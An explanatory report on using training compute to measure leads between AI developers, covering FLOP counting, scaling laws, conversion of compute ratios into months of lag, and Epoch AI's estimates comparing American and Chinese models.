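# Training compute gaps as a measure of the lead between AI developers

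## What training compute is and what it means to lead

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have mostly performed better, so analysts use it to gauge the effort behind a model and to compare developers. If a company trains its best model with ten times the compute of its rival's, analysts can describe its lead as a factor of ten, or convert that factor to months using the growth rate of compute across the field.

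The companies being compared are mainly American (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI) and Chinese (DeepSeek and its competitors). They do not publish compute figures for many of their models, so most of the available figures are outside estimates. Many of these come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Its database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems tracks training compute, model size, cost and hardware.

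### What the number counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The literature writes these large numbers in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a ten-gigawatt data center would hold chips with a combined peak speed of 2e22 FLOP/s. Running at 30 per cent of that peak for about 100 days, they would complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP.

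Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the institute's documentation that sets out its conventions for counting compute, treats a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and weights 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally. Equal weighting keeps the counting simple but makes the totals slightly less meaningful. Chips process lower-precision numbers faster, so a developer can raise its FLOP total by switching to a lower-precision format, without buying more hardware.

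Developers of language models spend these operations in stages. In pretraining, the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a checker grades the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour that earned good grades more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities and the later techniques draw them out.

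Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably used less than 10 per cent of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, but that compute for this kind of training has grown roughly tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training has also improved ability more per operation than pretraining has, so adding together the compute from the two stages has become a worse guide to what a model can do. A figure that covers only pretraining was close to the total in 2023 but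 may miss a large part of it now.

Training compute also excludes, by definition, the experiments that came before the run that produced the model. These can be extensive. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained on a podcast cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even as OpenAI's spending on all research and development compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one, and Epoch leaves the question open.

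### Why more compute has meant better models

The link between compute and quality rests on an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size by the same method and record each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text that it has not seen. The loss falls along a smooth curve, usually written as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

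where C is training compute, L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Because α is small, progress is steady but expensive. With α at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the removable error (own arithmetic), and the next 11 per cent costs another factor of ten. The practical value of the curve is that a developer can fit it on cheap models and read off roughly how good an expensive one will be.

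Loss does not directly measure what users care about, though. OpenAI reports its models' log-perplexity, which is this same loss, on one in-house dataset. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models that do advanced mathematics and cybersecurity work. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Benchmark scores, or results on standard sets of test questions, follow compute fairly predictably within one family of models. Epoch AI finds that scores across families with different methods and data still correlate with compute but are less predictable from it. This limits comparisons between companies, whose models belong to different families almost by definition. Even so, Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases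 in scale, and in 2024 called compute the best available predictor of broad capability.

### Three things called a lead

Two hypothetical developers, Aspen and Birch, release their best models on the same day. Aspen trained its model with 1e27 FLOP and Birch with 1e26.

The *compute gap* between the two developers is the ratio of their training compute totals, in this case ten to one. It compares inputs and does not measure time or quality.

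The *compute lag* is that ratio expressed as time. If the compute of the largest models grows four- to five-fold a year, a factor of ten corresponds to about 17 to 20 months (own arithmetic), so Birch trains at about the scale the frontier reached a year and a half ago. The lag gives no information about Birch's plans. Birch may close the gap within weeks if it has just rented a large data center, or never if it cannot buy chips.

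The *capability lag* is the time a follower takes to match a score on capability tests after the leader first reaches it. If Birch's model today matches a score that Aspen first reached six months ago, Birch is six months behind in capability, although it is a year and a half behind in compute. Its researchers may have found a training method that needs fewer operations, or they may have trained on the outputs of stronger models. With poorly chosen data, Birch might instead match Aspen's score two years late, which would make its capability lag longer than its compute lag. If Aspen used its 1e27 FLOP badly, Birch could be ahead in capability despite using less compute.

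GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although its final training run was probably smaller. Epoch AI explains why with illustrative round numbers. With new reasoning techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training can match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

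Epoch AI's table of models above 1e25 FLOP lists xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month of 2025, at 3.4e25, a gap of about 14 to one (own arithmetic). Epoch nonetheless counts the Claude model among the state-of-the-art systems of its time. The estimate for Claude is based on remarks about its cost and could lie anywhere from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, which would put the gap between about five and about 42 to one (own arithmetic, with Grok-3's figure held fixed). Even a fivefold gap would convert into most of a year of compute lag.

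### Why anyone measures inputs

Counting operations is useful alongside testing mainly because outsiders can see the hardware for a model before there is a model to test. Epoch tracks the construction of data centers through satellite images and permits. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. He expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Such estimates also cover systems that a developer has trained but not released, for which outsiders have no test scores.

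Compute is also what governments can act on. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and they affect Chinese companies' models only through the compute those companies can get. An official who wants to know what the controls achieve therefore needs a measure of compute. Counts of that compute are incomplete. One entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

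The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a legal threshold, placing general-purpose models above 1e25 FLOP in a stricter tier for systemic risk. Developers calculate the totals for their own models. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on two models of that name, adds up the operations in each training stage, arrives at 4.6e23 FLOP for the larger model, and concludes that the stricter tier does not apply. Checking a model against the threshold requires only that model's compute, while measuring a lead requires figures for two models and the error in each.

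Forecasters also use training compute data. Those who study AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up their own development, need to know how much compute the leading developer will have for it and how far behind the next one will be. The scenario *AI 2027* came with a separate compute forecast for this purpose. Other forecasters extrapolate from past growth. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) draws a trend through twelve models since 2012 and projects training runs of between 10^31.4 and 10^35.5 FLOP in 2035. Its fastest scenario has about 10,000 times as much compute as its slowest (own arithmetic), so the projection depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

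Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to publish and compare their pretraining loss, a serious alternative to comparing compute. Speaking personally, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the idea as better than using compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Microsoft promptly reported a score of 0.819 for one of its base models on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports publication but points out that the measure doesn't capture post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, hardly differ on OpenAI's own graph. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that use different tokenizers. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had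 access to OpenAI's data. Outsiders can estimate compute without a developer's permission, but they can't see pretraining loss unless the developer releases it, which is probably why compute remains in use despite its faults.

### The scale of actual training runs

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took an estimated 3e23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or some 67 times as much (own arithmetic). Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-4 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026.

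These compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest grade, "Speculative", because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. That grade means a 90 per cent interval spanning a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, the interval for GPT-4 would run from about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP (own arithmetic), and its upper end would exceed the figure for Grok 4. The grades are broad bins, and the real uncertainty about GPT-4 is likely narrower. Even so, the evidence is far too imprecise to support quoting a compute gap to two significant digits.

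Even less information is public about the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which launched the company's flagship, lists pre-training and reinforcement learning among the ingredients but gives no figure for either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The number of chips gives a speed, but calculating total compute also requires the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes about 3e26 FLOP for frontier runs of 2026 in general, not for any particular model. This is lower than the estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier.

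In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov unofficially estimates that a closed 2026 model was trained with 1.3e27 FLOP. He identifies it as "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's model of June 2026, and possibly also GPT-5.5. That would be 2.6 times the training compute of Grok 4 (own arithmetic). He bases the estimate on the power available to the leading developers and on how large a model their chips can hold and run at an acceptable speed, and he says that it depends on many assumptions. The method gives the training run that a developer with such hardware could sensibly have carried out. Nesov had no disclosure from Anthropic to show whether it did so.

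## Converting a compute ratio into months or years

To turn a compute ratio into a time, an analyst needs one more number, the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year. Call the ratio R and the yearly growth factor g. A year ago the leader trained with 1/g of its present compute, two years ago with 1/g², and t years ago with 1/g^t. The leader was therefore at the follower's present level when g^t was equal to R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

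lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

with the lag in years. Aspen, the hypothetical leader, trains with ten times Birch's compute. If frontier compute grows five-fold a year (5x for short), Birch's lag is 2.303 / 1.609, or about 1.4 years.

| Compute gap | Lag at 3x a year | Lag at 4x a year | Lag at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 3 to 1 | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
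| 10 to 1 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 to 1 | 3.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |

(All lags in the table are own arithmetic.)

Because the conversion is logarithmic, large ratios become fairly short times. If compute grows 5x a year, going from a ten-fold gap to a fifty-fold one adds just one year, and doubling a gap of any size adds about five months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. A leader that halves the compute in its training runs loses about five months of its lead at 5x growth and seven and a half at 3x (own arithmetic).

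An error in the compute ratio shifts the lag by a fixed number of months, whatever the size of the gap. If the true ratio is three times the estimate or a third of it, the lag at 5x annual growth is off by eight months, whether the estimated gap is two to one or fifty to one. This matters most for small gaps, because a developer estimated to be five months behind could actually be ahead. An error in the growth factor instead changes every lag by the same percentage. If the analyst assumes 5x annual growth, the true lags are 16 per cent longer than calculated if compute actually grows 4x a year, and 46 per cent longer if it grows 3x (own arithmetic).

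### Where the growth figure comes from

The usual estimate that training compute grows four- to five-fold a year comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI. Epoch had collected compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in its previous paper. It counted a model as notable if it had a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use. To study the frontier, Epoch's researchers kept only models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. They plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitted a line, whose slope gives the yearly growth factor. To estimate the error, they resampled the models at random 1,000 times and refitted the line each time.

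The lag implied by a compute ratio depends on the period and on which models are counted. The table shows the main fits of compute growth for frontier models and the lag each implies for a ten-fold gap.

| Models | Period | Yearly growth (interval) | Lag for a ten-fold gap, own arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 17 months (16 to 17) |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 19 months (17 to 22) |
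| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 23 months (20 to 27) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 17 months (14 to 24) |

These are 90 per cent intervals, although the study labels the one for language models as 90 per cent in its text and 80 per cent in its summary of results.

A single straight line from 2010 to 2024 fits the frontier badly. A line with a bend or a jump fit better in all 1,000 redrawn samples, and the best-fitting bend came around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly before then because their experiments were small compared with the available hardware, whereas runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters of chips, which took longer to assemble. The 5.3x figure averages over both periods, so the growth rate after the bend is better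 for converting a recent gap.

That later rate depends heavily on two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's systems for playing the board game Go. Both used an enormous amount of training compute for their time, most of it to generate their own data by simulating games. Including them pulls up the trend line before 2018 and flattens it afterwards, which lowers recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. There is a good case for leaving them out, because they have little in common with the language models that people now compare, but the decision changes the lag for a ten-fold gap by almost four months.

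The definition of the frontier matters about as much. Epoch's 2022 paper used a statistical threshold to select models trained with well above the average compute of their time. Applied to the newer data, that definition gives growth of 3.7x a year for 2010 to 2024, compared with 5.3x for the ten largest models. Using a number other than ten makes little difference, since growth over the whole period is between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for any cut-off from the five largest models to the twenty largest.

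A growth rate for the whole field is a more defensible basis for the conversion than the leading company's own rate, because the data on individual companies are too thin. The study estimates that the compute used for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x. A ten-fold gap behind OpenAI would then equal anything from 12 to 30 months (own arithmetic). The company's five flagship GPT models alone give 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to 63x. Google DeepMind's rate is 4.9x and Meta's is 7.1x, but the intervals for the three companies overlap, which also supports using a common rate.

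Epoch AI also checked the rate against the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP, growth of 4x a year would put the largest model at 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x would put it at 3e25. GPT-4 is estimated at 2e25. For December 2023, the two rates give 4e25 and 8e25, and Google's Gemini Ultra is estimated at 5e25. Training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (own arithmetic).

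This check is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to estimate the growth rate. The study's estimates using only data from before GPT-3 are 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating at those rates would have given between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for March 2023 (own arithmetic). GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

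Newer data have moved the figure toward the upper end of "four- to five-fold". Epoch AI now estimates growth of roughly 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from 4x to 6x. Across that interval, a ten-fold gap equals 15 to 20 months (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, expresses the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5x, but its chart of training compute comes from Epoch's database, so it does not independently confirm the rate.

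The growth factor is better established than the compute of most individual models. If Epoch's estimates were all too high by the same proportion, the growth factor calculated from them would not change.

### What the growth consists of

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The growth factor of compute is therefore the product of the growth factors of these quantities. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the four quantities for frontier models since 2018.

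The number of chips grew fastest, at 1.69x a year (1.50x to 1.91x, from the 10th to the 90th percentile). Run length grew 1.53x a year (1.37x to 1.71x) and the speed of each chip 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x). On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilization rose by perhaps 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had estimates, and Epoch left it out of the breakdown.

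The growth rates of the three main factors multiply to 3.6x a year (own arithmetic), less than the 4.2x a year that the same analysis finds for training compute directly. The figures differ because many models have an estimate for one quantity but not another. For the models with estimates of all three factors, the product grew 4.3x a year.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has been rising 3.5x a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. So the growth factor in the formula largely reflects how fast companies have been willing to raise their budgets, and it could change if investors become more or less willing to fund them.

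Longer runs are the component with the clearest limit. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months do not pay. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and has to decide when to start training. An earlier start leaves more time for the run but commits the developer to the chips and algorithms of an earlier date. If chips and algorithms together improve G-fold a year, a run of L years yields an amount of useful training proportional to

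L × G^(−L)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, while the second falls because each extra month means starting with methods a month older. The product is largest when L = 1 / ln(G). Epoch's central estimates are 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for hardware performance per dollar, so G is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (the derivation is this report's own arithmetic, and the result matches Epoch's figure). Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

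At their present rate of growth, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes smooth progress and a developer that cannot improve its methods once a run has begun, though real developers have some room to do so. Epoch believes that engineers can add new chips mid-run, so it left growing budgets out of the calculation. A stricter version that includes growing budgets gives a limit of six months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead assumes a limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029.

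Either way, compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. The same analysis finds growth of 4.8x a year among the five largest language models since 2020, and estimates that it would have been 3.2x had every run lasted one year. At 3.2x, a ten-fold gap is worth two years, compared with a year and a half at 4.8x (own arithmetic). Developers can make up some of the loss by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The leading developers have grown their compute faster than this by taking a rising share of the total, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once that share is large.

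A slowdown in compute growth in 2027 would not change a lag measured in 2026, because the formula uses growth that has already happened. In later comparisons, the same ratio would correspond to a longer time.

### Three readings of one gap

So far, "lag" has meant the time since the leader's trend passed the follower's level. Writers also use the word for two other quantities, often without saying which one they mean. The three can differ by a year or more for the same pair of developers.

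The formula gives *the lag on the leader's trend* when g is the growth rate at the frontier. For Birch, this lag is 1.4 years, as calculated above.

*The catch-up time at the follower's pace* is how long Birch will need to reach the compute that Aspen uses today. The formula is the same, but g is now Birch's growth rate. If Birch's compute grows only 3x a year, Birch needs 2.1 years. Aspen's compute will also have grown by then, so Birch will still be behind. To close the gap, Birch's compute would have to grow faster than Aspen's.

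*The age of the leader's run* is the time since Aspen first trained a model as large as Birch's present one. If Aspen did so 22 months ago, the lead is 22 months, even if the trend line implies a different figure. This measure requires no growth rate, but it requires a fairly complete record of past models.

The catch-up time is in effect a forecast of the future lag. If both growth rates hold, Birch will reach Aspen's current level in 2.1 years, and on that day it will be 2.1 years behind on Aspen's trend. When the follower grows more slowly than the leader, the catch-up time is always longer than the current lag.

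The age of the leader's run differs from the lag implied by the trend because the compute of the largest models grows in jumps. GPT-4 was the first model above 1e25 FLOP. At 5x growth a year from there, the frontier would have reached 1e26 FLOP around March 2024 (own arithmetic). The first model above 1e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates was Grok-3, eleven months later, in February 2025. Different Epoch tables list it at 3.5e26 or 4.6e26 FLOP. Followers that reach 1.1e26 and 3e26 FLOP would therefore both have to date their lag from Grok-3, although the second used almost three times as much compute.

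Growth in the largest known training run also paused afterwards. Grok 4 still held the record fourteen months after its release. Transformer attributes the pause in pretraining growth to a shortage of GPUs, since even the richest companies need time to build data centers, and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. GPT-5, which had a smaller final run, came out during this period. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the growth, but OpenAI has not published a compute figure for Astra.

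During such a pause, the trend line rises above the largest known model. A line that rises 5x a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 3.4e27 FLOP in September 2026, nearly seven times Grok 4's compute (own arithmetic). An analyst who compares a follower with the line will report a lag fourteen months longer than one who compares it with Grok 4. Nesov's unofficial estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for a closed model of 2026 is between the two. If correct, it would mean that the frontier kept growing, but at less than 5x a year.

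### The January 2025 study of Chinese language models

A widely used comparison between China and the rest of the world shows how much it matters how a compute gap is interpreted. In January 2025, Epoch AI examined how fast the training compute of Chinese language models was growing and estimated that they would need about two years to reach the level of models from elsewhere.

The researchers took a snapshot of the institute's database on 7 January 2025. It contained 2,233 models with a known date and a compute estimate, 485 of them from China. They classed a model as Chinese if at least one of the organizations behind it had its headquarters in the People's Republic. For each group, they kept the models that were among its ten largest on release, and then only the language and multimodal models (those that also handle images or sound) from 2018 onward. They left out the AlphaGo systems,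 as in the earlier study, and fine-tuned versions of other models. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

Epoch had no compute estimate for eleven important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred their compute from benchmark scores. This is questionable in a study of inputs, because it assumes that those developers turned compute into performance about as efficiently as everyone else. However, the results were nearly the same with or without the eleven models. Epoch may also cover Chinese models less well, because its team has more trouble finding them through Chinese documents and websites, though the team thinks this problem is small at the frontier.

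The researchers then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute, allowing each line one bend or upward jump. For the Chinese models, they chose a line that bends in October 2021 and then rises 2.9x a year. For the others, they chose a line with no bend or jump that rises 4.8x a year. The difference is smaller for the largest model in each group at any given time, whose compute has grown 3.1x a year in China and 4.2x a year elsewhere since late 2021.

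The two years are the time Chinese models, growing at their own rate of 2.9x a year, would need to catch up to the other line's January 2025 level. Two years of growth at that rate is 2.9², so the gap between the two lines was about eightfold (own arithmetic). Since "about two years" is rounded, a gap of anywhere from six- to elevenfold would be consistent with it.

On the leaders' trend the same gap is much shorter:

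ln(8.4) / ln(4.8) ≈ 1.4 years (own arithmetic)

Both figures are correct. In January 2025 the largest Chinese language models used about as much training compute as the trend outside China had reached in late summer 2023. At their own growth rate, they would reach the trend's January 2025 level in early 2027. A reader who takes "two years" to mean that Chinese developers in January 2025 were at the trend's early 2023 level overstates the lag by about seven months.

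The catch-up time is also more sensitive than the lag to statistical choices. Epoch AI selected its fits by a rule that weighs closeness to the data against the number of parameters and prefers the simpler line when the difference is small. Without that preference, the Chinese line jumps in April 2021 and then rises 3.5x a year, while the other line bends in December 2019 and then rises 4.3x a year. The catch-up time falls from two years to about a year and a half. The implied gap becomes roughly six and a half to one, and the lag on the leaders' trend is 1.3 years, almost the same as before (own arithmetic). The data are good enough to estimate how far apart the two groups were in early 2025, but they are much less informative about the Chinese group's growth rate, on which the catch-up time depends.

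If both chosen rates had continued, the gap would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, from eightfold in January 2025 to 23-fold in January 2027 (own arithmetic).

### What Epoch AI has found since

The study is now almost two years old, and its forecast has been neither especially accurate nor especially inaccurate. Epoch AI's newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, "though not dramatically so". It offers a weak guess that the gap in overall compute, which includes research and serving users, has hardly changed. It describes the data on training compute as confusing, because the models with the most compute are not always the best. It describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, and offers the same guess about Doubao Pro, a large Chinese model.

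More recently, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. It also reported that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Converting a ratio between data centers into time requires the growth rate of data centers. The rate of 5x a year describes training runs, which have grown partly by lasting longer. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger's fourteen-fold gap equals about 27 months. At 5x a year, it would be 20 months (own arithmetic).

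All three readings can be calculated for an individual Chinese model. An Epoch AI table comparing American and Chinese capabilities lists an estimated 1.5e25 FLOP of training compute for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and 5.0e26 for Grok 4, from July 2025. That 33-to-one gap equals 2.2 years on the leaders' trend of 5x a year. At the Chinese pace of 2.9x a year from the January 2025 study, Alibaba would need 3.3 years to reach Grok 4's level. GPT-4, the first model with at least as much compute as Qwen3-Max, came out two and a half years before it. The ratio and the three time gaps are this report's own calculations.

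The choice of leader affects the lag more than the choice of reading. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index of capabilities, and the same table lists its training compute as an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP. That is 4.4 times the estimate for Qwen3-Max, which puts Qwen3-Max 11 months behind GPT-5 on the leaders' trend, less than half its lag behind Grok 4 (own arithmetic). Epoch grades the compute estimates for all three models "Speculative", and a tenfold error in any one of them would change any lag calculated from it by 17 months.

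## How training compute is inferred from disclosures and hardware

The reliability of a comparison between two developers depends on the evidence about each model's compute. The best evidence is a total the developer has published. Without one, analysts calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the developer has released neither set of figures, analysts can make a rough estimate from the model's test scores and derive an upper limit from the data center where the company trains its models.

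### Published totals

In 2022, developers still released enough detail that research papers routinely listed compute totals. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives parameters, training tokens and FLOP for every size of GPT-3 and of three model families from Google and DeepMind. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.14e23 FLOP to train. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, took 5.63e23. Google's PaLM took 2.5e24, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

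The training compute figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla equal six times the parameters times the tokens (own arithmetic). This is the standard counting formula, explained below, so the figures were probably calculated rather than measured on the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that developers rarely report training compute and that those who do often leave out how they estimated it.

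A published total may also leave out some of the training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a figure of 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but this covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column, but its training totals include the compute of any existing model that a developer used as a component. Two totals are comparable only if they cover the same stages.

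### Counting operations

For most language models, analysts use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. For each parameter, it needs two FLOP to carry the error back through the network and two more to calculate the adjustment.

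A token counts toward D each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. An analyst who used the size of the dataset instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

N needs similar care in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The compute per token depends on the active parameters, the ones the token passes through. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters in its compute estimates for open models. If a developer publishes only the total number of parameters, the analyst has to guess the active share. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, using the total would inflate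 the estimate twentyfold, or by almost two years of compute lag at 5x annual growth (own arithmetic).

The formula omits the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This compute rises with the length of the text, but the amount omitted is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8e25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06e25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Analysts would need the detailed count for a model that trained mostly on texts of that length.

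A larger omission arises when models generate their own training data. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing requires only forward passes, which use two FLOP per parameter per token, while training uses six. Writing the 100 answers takes 200 units of compute and training on the ten takes 60, so an estimate that counted only the training tokens would miss more than three-quarters of the total (own arithmetic). Outsiders rarely know how many answers a developer discarded.

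Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method when it has enough information to use both, because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilization rate. Developers can also count operations before training begins, since they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance.

### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

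OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its early image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 V100-days to train, where a V100-day is one day of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that the run achieved 30 per cent of this speed and so estimates that training used 8.1e21 FLOP.

Utilization is the usual unknown. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent. An analyst who assumes 40 per cent will therefore rarely be wrong by more than a factor of two. The number format can matter as much, because chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Epoch AI cites a medical model, MedBERT, whose developers named the chip and the training time but not the format or the circuits they used, and these missing details could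 change the estimate fourfold.

The hardware method works for any training technique because it counts everything the chips did, including generating answers that the developer discarded, so it cannot separate one activity from another. Meta reports in its model card for the Llama 3.1 family that training took 39.3 million GPU-hours in total, of which the largest model used 30.84 million. An analyst who had only the total and assigned it all to the largest model would overestimate that model's compute by 27 per cent (own arithmetic).

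Chip-hours can give a very misleading estimate of training compute, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. The language model in the example has one billion parameters and used 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilization and concludes that the model took 6.5e23 FLOP. By the counting formula, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute (own arithmetic), but no other language model in the same annex trained on more than 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below half their peak speed or the reported hours included other work.

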